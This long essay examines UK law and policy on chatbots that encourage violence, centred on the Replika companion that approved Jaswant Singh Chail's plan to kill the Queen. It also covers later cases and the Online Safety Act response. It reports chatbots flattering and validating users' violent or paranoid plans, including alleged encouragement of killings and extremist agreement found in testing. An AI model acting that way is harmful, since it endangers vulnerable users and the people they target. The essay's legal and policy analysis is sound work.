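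The sender would have faced a much greater risk under the ordinary criminal law. Telling Chail that his plan was wise, that he had to try, or that he could go earlier than planned could each encourage a murder. Humanist Discussion Group's *what chatbots chat you into* reproduces a further exchange from the *London Review of Books*, in which Chail asked if he would be able to do it and Sarai replied, "You will." A sender who intended to encourage the killing could be guilty under section 44 even though nobody harmed the Queen. He might also be an accomplice to the Treason Act offence that Chail committed.

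Soliciting murder, an offence under section 4 of the Offences Against the Person Act 1861, fits the facts even more closely. It covers anyone who encourages or tries to persuade another person to commit murder, and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

A conviction would not be certain. The sender could say he thought the conversation was role-play, and could point to the messages telling Chail that his purpose was to live. Under section 44, he could not be convicted merely because the encouragement was a foreseeable result of what he wrote.

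If the plot counted as terrorism, failing to report it could also be a crime. Hall's report mentions a boy, then 15, who had been in online contact with a rapper inspired by Islamic State. A court convicted the boy of failing to tell the authorities what the rapper intended.

If a chatbot sends Chail the same words, there is no human author whose intention a jury could assess. The software cannot solicit a murder, join a conspiracy or owe a duty to call the police. Prosecutors would have to turn to Luka, which had built and supplied the app for companionship. Nothing in the published evidence suggests that anyone there wanted Chail to attack the Queen, believed that he would, or had read his messages. Without such proof, the offences that could apply to a human sender would not apply to Luka. Chail could still be prosecuted, and was, so any gap in liability is on the supplier's side.

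Luka's position is not obviously a defect in the law, however, because serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. Hall makes a similar point about Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper at Finsbury Park Mosque in 2017 after becoming obsessed with a BBC documentary about grooming gangs. The BBC was not liable, and Hall thinks broadcasters rightly have no duty to censor themselves in case a viewer turns violent. A companion app differs because its user may describe his plans to it, as Chail did. This is a good reason to require companies to detect and respond to such messages, but a weaker reason to treat their staff as terrorists.

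### Public bots and the question of control

Hall's other scenario is a bot on a platform such as X or Telegram, where many people can see its replies. This audience makes the documentary offences relevant, but prosecutors still have to connect a person to the bot's words. Hall thought a user who prompted the bot could be guilty of encouraging terrorism only if he could predict what it would produce. The offence of displaying a banned group's symbols would be easier to prove. His example is a user who tells a bot that he loves Hamas and asks for the group's flag to show his online friends. The bot's creator would usually avoid liability, because he has published nothing himself and has no provable link to the users.

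The argument that chatbots are unpredictable is strong when it concerns their exact words, but weaker when somebody has given the bot a fixed character. Whoever wrote the profile of Abu Mohammad al-Adna, the Islamic State bot that Hall had encountered on Character.AI, had little reason to be surprised when it praised the group.

The Online Safety Act 2023 approaches the problem through the duties of online services. To decide whether material is illegal, a service may have to infer what the person responsible for it intended. For bots, section 192 requires the service to consider the conduct or state of mind of the person "who may be assumed to control the bot", or of the actual controller if the service knows who that is. This rule governs how services judge content and does not make the supposed controller guilty of a crime.

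Hall objected that the Act does not explain what controlling a bot means. Draft guidance from Ofcom, the regulator, treated bots as simple tools for posting pre-programmed messages. That description fits a spam account but is hard to apply to Sarai, because Chail had created the companion and prompted its replies, while Luka ran the underlying software. If Chail was the controller, the test would be whether he intended to encourage himself, and if Luka was, there is no sign that it intended to encourage terrorism.

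The gap in criminal liability also limits the Act, which defines terrorism content by reference to existing terrorism offences. If a chatbot's reply involves no such offence, a service has no duty to treat it as terrorism content. Even apart from this gap, the Act was poorly suited to private companion apps. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out that the Act mainly reflects "pre-AI concerns" and places its duties on search engines and on services through which users share content with each other.

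### An offence of making the tool

Hall thought that if Parliament did want to act, any new offence should not require a connection between a chatbot's maker and a particular user. His model was section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which deals with hacking tools. It applies to anybody who "makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply" a program intending it for use in computer crime, and to anybody who supplies one believing that such use is likely. Hall called this a tool-based offence. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone used the tool, or even that its maker had given it to anyone. A similar law covers fraud tools, and a bill that lapsed at the 2024 election would have covered templates for 3D-printed guns.

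The difficulty is defining a "terrorist chatbot". Hall first considered an offence of making or supplying any generative AI with the intention that it produce statements encouraging terrorism. He rejected this as too broad because it would cover people experimenting for satirical purposes. It could also cover the developers of general models, since the law can treat a person as intending a result that he knows is virtually certain. A company with millions of users may well know that some of them will generate terrorist material.

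Hall found it more acceptable to limit the offence to a program specially designed to produce terrorist content, where its maker knew this and intended or believed that people would use it for that purpose. But he foresaw "immense difficulties" in proving that anyone had designed a chatbot to produce material within such a narrow legal category.

He therefore preferred an offence of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He thought this probably covered most terrorist propaganda and would be easier to prove. It would also avoid labelling people as terrorists when they did not need the special supervision that follows a terrorism conviction. The coverage would be incomplete, though. Hall's report describes an anarchist who wrote a bomb-making manual and conspiracy theorists who planned to damage phone masts. A chatbot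 promoting either cause might not stir up hatred on any of those grounds.

The offence would not have covered Sarai. Hall describes it as a chatbot "trained up as a virtual girlfriend", so it was not designed to stir up hatred. The replies that Hilliard and the press quoted approved of a plan to kill one particular woman and did not attack any racial, religious or sexual group. The rejected terrorist-chatbot offence would not have covered Sarai either, because Luka had not designed the app for terrorism. To make Luka liable, Parliament would have to penalise a company for releasing an unsafe product, which Hall had ruled out as a basis for terrorism liability. His proposal is aimed at deliberately malicious chatbots, though he was unaware of anyone designing one to radicalise people.

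### Whether to legislate at all

Hall gave the arguments against a new law more space than those in favour. Terrorists exploit all kinds of technology, including vans, and he found little evidence of an existing problem that required legislation. Many developers are overseas and beyond the reach of British police. The threat of a terrorism conviction could discourage innovation and drive skilled people away from the UK, and technical change could soon make the law obsolete.

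He was also concerned about remoteness, the principle that people should not be criminally liable for harm too distant from their own actions. The internet already contains much violent material that leads to very little terrorism. Free expression was another reason for caution, because the same software helps people with poor literacy write to officials and lets others use information in languages they cannot read.

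Hall addressed some of these points. He said that the internet had changed terrorism and that Parliament had taken many years to respond. Chatbots might be especially dangerous to the isolated people, including children, who had already proved susceptible online. He also argued that even if prosecutions were rare, a terrorism offence would send technology companies a "powerful signal" that they should not offer terrorist chatbots to the public. This argument counts against his preference for a hatred offence, which would send a less direct signal about terrorism. He had little answer on overseas developers, saying only that anybody running a terrorist bot farm in the UK would probably be committing other terrorist offences, which suggests that the police could often arrest them without a new law.

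Hall was more cautious in the annex than in his January 2024 *Telegraph* article, which ran under a headline calling for "new terror laws". In both, he made new law conditional and wanted it to cover people who create malicious bots. In the article, he also wanted it to be able to cover the big technology companies in the worst cases. By July 2025 he considered the makers of general-purpose models too remote for terrorism liability, and he asked the government only to consider an offence based on hatred.

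## Later cases and the government's response, July 2025 to December 2026

Hall wrote in his July 2025 report that he knew of no case besides Chail's, in the UK or abroad, in which a chatbot seemed to have discussed planning an attack. Other cases have since emerged, but in most of them people used a chatbot for practical help. Cases in which a chatbot is said to have approved of violence, as Sarai did, remain rare, and there is much less evidence about them than the court heard about Chail.

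### Practical help with attacks

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, has counted at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in August 2025 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police alleged that the teenager had used AI in the planning. ICCT mainly examined whether AI helps attackers prepare, so its count does not show how many people chatbots encouraged.

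Allen had made a similar list in December 2025. It included a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, a mass stabbing at a school in Finland and the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on New Year's Day. Allen said the help in these cases included advice on homemade explosives and other parts of the planning.

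Hall's statement may have been correct when he wrote it. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026), he said that he normally gives the Home Secretary a draft of each annual report in November, and he regretted that the government had not published the previous report until the following July. If he kept to that timetable, he finished the draft of that previous report in November 2024, before any of the attacks on Allen's list.

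These plots cause fewer difficulties for the criminal law than Chail's conversation does, because existing terrorism offences can apply to the user. They are also weak evidence that chatbots give people violent intentions, because somebody who asks how to build a bomb usually already wants one.

### Cases of alleged encouragement

Allen wrote that Chail's was still the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone radicalise themselves towards political violence. That claim goes further than the court, which made no finding that Sarai had strengthened Chail's plan.

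The closest parallel is the case of a 17-year-old in France, which was before the courts when Allen wrote. *You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025), a companion article published three days after his first, reports that the teenager allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare a jihadist attack, which the authorities foiled. The teenager also claimed that ChatGPT was partly responsible for the radicalisation. This claim is weak evidence for now, because a defendant has an obvious reason to make it and Allen does not quote any of the messages or establish whether the teenager held jihadist views before using ChatGPT.

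Two other incidents from the summer of 2025 had no clear political motive. In Greenwich, Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg, aged 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, because he believed she had been spying on him and had tried to poison him. His AI companion, which he called Bobby, allegedly fed his paranoia. If the allegation is right, Bobby confirmed false beliefs that made a relative look dangerous, whereas Sarai approved of a plan that Chail described to it. The police found Soelberg dead as well, so psychiatrists will not argue about his state of mind in a criminal court, as they did about Chail's.

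In June 2025 police shot and killed Alex Taylor, 35, who was wielding a knife. Taylor had a long history of mental illness and had become deeply attached to a ChatGPT persona named Juliet. He thought OpenAI had murdered Juliet a week earlier while trying to eliminate models that had become conscious. Allen describes ChatGPT as the object of Taylor's delusion, much as Hilliard described Sarai when he explained Chail's psychosis. Allen's summary contains no suggestion that ChatGPT approved of an attack.

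The most direct allegation of encouragement comes from a lawsuit filed in Texas in December 2024, which claims that a chatbot on Character.AI tried to turn a 17-year-old against his parents and suggested that killing them was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. This is the claimants' account, not a court's finding. Civil law avoids some of the obstacles Hall identified, because a claimant can argue that a company designed its product carelessly without having to prove that anybody there wanted violence. A successful claim would probably lead to compensation, which seems a more natural remedy for a badly designed companion app than a terrorism conviction. However, it does less to prevent harm, because the victim or the family usually has to sue after the event.

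### The recruiter and the mirror

Allen's two articles for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology distinguish two kinds of chatbot that Hall had tended to discuss together in 2023. The first is about bots that extremists might build to recruit people, and the second is about companions and general assistants that gradually come to agree with a user's violent or deluded ideas. Allen thinks the agreeable companion is probably the greater danger in the near term.

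Hall found little evidence that recruiting bots exist, so he argued mainly from what other criminals have done. Fraudsters and hackers already have purpose-built chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. A Massachusetts man sentenced in July 2025 for years of harassment and cyberstalking had used one victim's personal data to make three sexually explicit bots that impersonated her and told strangers who she was and where to find her. Gab, a far-right social network, has a chatbot called Arya that repeats conspiracy theories and antisemitic claims.

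These examples show that people with bad intentions can build or adapt chatbots fairly easily, but not that such a bot can persuade anyone to join a movement. A tool for writing fraudulent emails does not have to change its user's beliefs. Allen also cited FBI director Kash Patel, who told the US Senate in September 2025 that members of violent nihilistic communities were releasing chatbots because these worked faster than humans. Allen was cautious about this claim because the FBI had published nothing about the investigations, and it was unclear whom Patel was counting as a nihilistic extremist.

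Allen begins his case for worrying about companion chatbots with older media. John Hinckley shot President Reagan in 1981 to impress Jodie Foster, after becoming obsessed with the film *Taxi Driver*, and Mark Chapman, who murdered John Lennon, identified with the hero of *The Catcher in the Rye*. Millions of other people had enjoyed the same works harmlessly. Allen thinks a chatbot differs from a film, which is the same for every viewer, because it adapts its answers to each user and may remember earlier conversations. An unstable user can therefore receive what looks like independent confirmation of his fantasy.

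Allen concluded that radicalisation by chatbot, though very rare, is "far more likely" than violence inspired by a film such as *Taxi Driver*. The mechanism is plausible, but he gave no rates for either and had collected too few cases to estimate them. He was more careful about the thousands of people who chat with bots modelled on murderers and school shooters. He thought most were probably curious, and compared them with players of violent video games, whom research has not found to be more violent on average. He was concerned only about people who already have severe mental health problems and use a chatbot without good safeguards.

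### Testing for agreement

Experiments can at least establish how often chatbots go along with extreme ideas. Allen cited research suggesting that a chatbot's agreement may increase "attitude extremity and overconfidence" among users, meaning that they hold more extreme views and feel surer of them, though this is still far from being willing to kill.

The counter-extremism think tank ISD examined the problem more directly in *Radicalisation in closed loops* (July 2026), which sets out a method for assessing general-purpose and companion chatbots in the private, sustained conversations that Hall had warned about. ISD argued that research on social media was a poor guide because it had concentrated on harmful posts and contact between users. With a chatbot, a person can try out ideas and air grievances in private, and many chatbots both flatter users and simulate human closeness.

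*Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, a newsletter article that appears to describe the same study, reports that Arya gave higher-risk answers 162 times out of 180 (90 per cent), compared with roughly one in 30 for mainstream systems. Companion chatbots were generally more likely to validate users emotionally or uncritically, perhaps because disagreement would disturb the rapport they are designed to maintain. The assessment also caught answers that a search for forbidden words would miss, such as one that discourages violence without challenging the conspiracy theory that makes it look reasonable.

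That last finding is relevant to Windsor. Sarai had accepted Chail's description of himself as an assassin, but it also told him that his purpose was to live, which a crude test might have counted as a safe reply. The study is good evidence that companion apps still have the weakness Chail encountered. It measured only what chatbots wrote, not how people reacted, so it doesn't show how many users become more dangerous because of that weakness.

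Far more people use chatbots now than in 2021. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in 10 children and about two thirds of adults use them, some in both groups for companionship. Very few of these users will resemble Chail. The one-in-30 rate comes from a test about extremism, so it cannot be applied to everyday conversations.

### The Home Secretary's answer

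Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, replied to Hall's report on 11 December 2025. She accepted seven of his ten recommendations in full and two in part, and rejected one. In *Response to the 2023 annual report*, Mahmood (2025) noted his conclusion that existing terrorism law and the Serious Crime Act 2007 are generally sufficient where somebody intends to use generative AI for terrorism. She recognised "some practical challenges" in applying terrorism law to upstream actors such as developers and data engineers. Her department was already considering how to legislate against these risks as part of wider plans for AI, and she agreed to include Hall's recommendation in that work.

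In her letter, she described the difficulty as reaching developers while allowing the AI industry to grow. She did not promise a new offence, name a bill or set a date. She also did not discuss Chail, the problem of conversations that nobody else sees, or what a companion app should do when a user says he is going to kill someone.

By contrast, several of Hall's other proposals were already in the Crime and Policing Bill. One was the youth diversion order, which is meant to steer people aged 21 and under away from terrorism without necessarily prosecuting them. Chail was 19 when he went to Windsor, so he would have been young enough for such an order. But the police would have had to know about his plan, which he had confided to Sarai, and to regard it as terrorism-related.

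Hall returned to chatbots briefly in his report on 2024, published on 29 April 2026. He wrote that the government had accepted his recommendation "to look at whether" it should consider legislation on stirring up racial hatred that would cover people who create and distribute specially trained terrorist chatbots. The commitment is very limited, as his wording accurately reflects, and it is narrower than the offence he had outlined in 2025, which covered hatred based on religion and sexuality as well as race.

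The Crime and Policing Bill contained an offence of the type Hall wanted, but he pointed out in *Round 2* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2026), a note dated 3 March, that its ban on possessing AI tools applied only to those that generate images of child sexual abuse. Ministers were therefore willing to penalise people for having a harmful program, whether or not anyone had used it, but had not extended the ban to programs designed to promote terrorism or hatred.

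### Online safety duties for chatbots

The government moved faster on regulation, for reasons unconnected with Chail. Users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, had generated child abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, describes how this scandal led ministers to seek powers to bring chatbots clearly within the Online Safety Act. They announced the plan on 15 February 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. They aimed to require chatbot services that might otherwise fall outside the Act to protect users from illegal content (Katten, *Terry Green Quoted by Lexology Pro*).

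RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (30 March 2026) summarises a short guide to the existing rules on Ofcom's website. The Act covers a chatbot if it is part of a service where users encounter one another's content, works as a search service, or publishes pornography. Many standalone chatbots do none of these things, so the Act does not cover them.

On this reading, the Act probably applied to the Islamic State character that Hall encountered on Character.AI, because one user had made it and shared it with others. It would not apply to a private conversation with a companion like Sarai merely because the user was discussing an assassination. Replika's adult role-play might bring parts of the app under the rules on pornography, but those rules are meant to keep children away from sexual material and would not require the company to act on a threat to kill.

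Ministers chose to take powers to change the Online Safety Act later rather than write detailed duties for chatbots into a bill. Hall explained in March that the proposed section 216A would let them amend any provision of the Act by regulations to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated material and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, the crimes that receive special attention under the Act. A separate proposal, section 214A, would let ministers restrict children's access to internet services.

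Hall saw the attraction of acting quickly, but he was uneasy about both proposals. Each House of Parliament would have a single vote on any regulations and could not amend them. Section 216A was so broad that ministers could in principle use it to create criminal offences. He suggested ruling out that use, which would have closed off a quick way to introduce his own chatbot offence. In *Another Software Update to Online Safety* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2026), written the next day, he complained that the government was "legislating at speed to allow itself to legislate at speed".

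The two bills became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 at the end of April. *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says the government was expected to use its new powers to strengthen AI regulation through secondary legislation. Until it does, standalone companion apps have no new duties.

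The government gave priority to protecting children. More than 116,000 people and organisations responded to its consultation on growing up online. On 8 September 2026 Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, presented the next steps to the Commons as a plan to protect children (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). Inside Global Tech's *Online Safety* reports that ministers intended to bring the first regulations to Parliament before the end of 2026 and have protections in force in spring 2027. Much of the original Act is also still being phased in, and Woodhouse (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, expects full implementation by mid-2027.

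Chail was an adult, so restrictions for children would not have covered him, and neither would Character.AI's own ban on users under 18, announced in October 2025. Hall supported greater protection for children, and thought that under-16s who could not use chatbots would be far less likely to be radicalised by them. But he asked what would happen to 17-year-olds and young adults, and warned that age limits work only if companies apply them and Ofcom notices when they do not. Such limits would have missed most of the 248 people arrested in Great Britain for terrorism-related offences in 2024. According to Hall's figures, 39 of them were children and 121 were over 30.

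Regulations under the broader power could apply to a conversation like Chail's, depending on how ministers word them. A duty covering only illegal AI-generated content might achieve little, because it is doubtful that Sarai's replies, which no human wrote, were illegal. A duty covering the use of AI to facilitate crime would be more promising, because it could apply to what the user was planning. It might require a companion app to recognise a serious threat and stop encouraging it, or to alert somebody. Preparing a terrorist attack is a priority offence, but Chail's plan may not have met the legal definition of terrorism. To be sure of covering a similar case, ministers would have to address threats of serious violence whatever the motive.

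### Hall's last months in office

In a speech in Manchester on 2 July 2026, Hall argued that regulators should worry less about false information online and more about emotional manipulation. In *Online Content or Online Emotion* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2026), he quoted a former director of Europol on how vulnerable lonely young people are to "somebody who gives them attention". Much of what Hall said about these young people could describe a user of Replika, but he mentioned chatbots only in passing, when he listed banning them among the government's options.

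Hall proposed removing anonymity from social media accounts that stir up anger on a large scale. This would not affect companion apps, whose messages go to a single user and have no anonymous author. He also described two young prisoners he had met that year, who had become involved in extreme right-wing terrorism or related crimes as teenagers. One had found a forum devoted to a particular kind of violence. The other had followed a social media platform's recommendations to extremists, who invited the child to their website. Hall did not mention a chatbot in either story. Two cases prove little, but they are a reminder that forums and social media can still lead young people into terrorism.

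Hall had planned one last annual report, on the digital side of terrorism and counter-terrorism. The website of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation did not list it among its reports at the end of November 2026, a week after Rupert Jones was due to succeed Hall. The site's *Speeches and articles* page had no speeches by Jones by then either. His statement, which the Home Office published with news of his appointment, mentioned fairness, effectiveness, liberty and security, but not chatbots.
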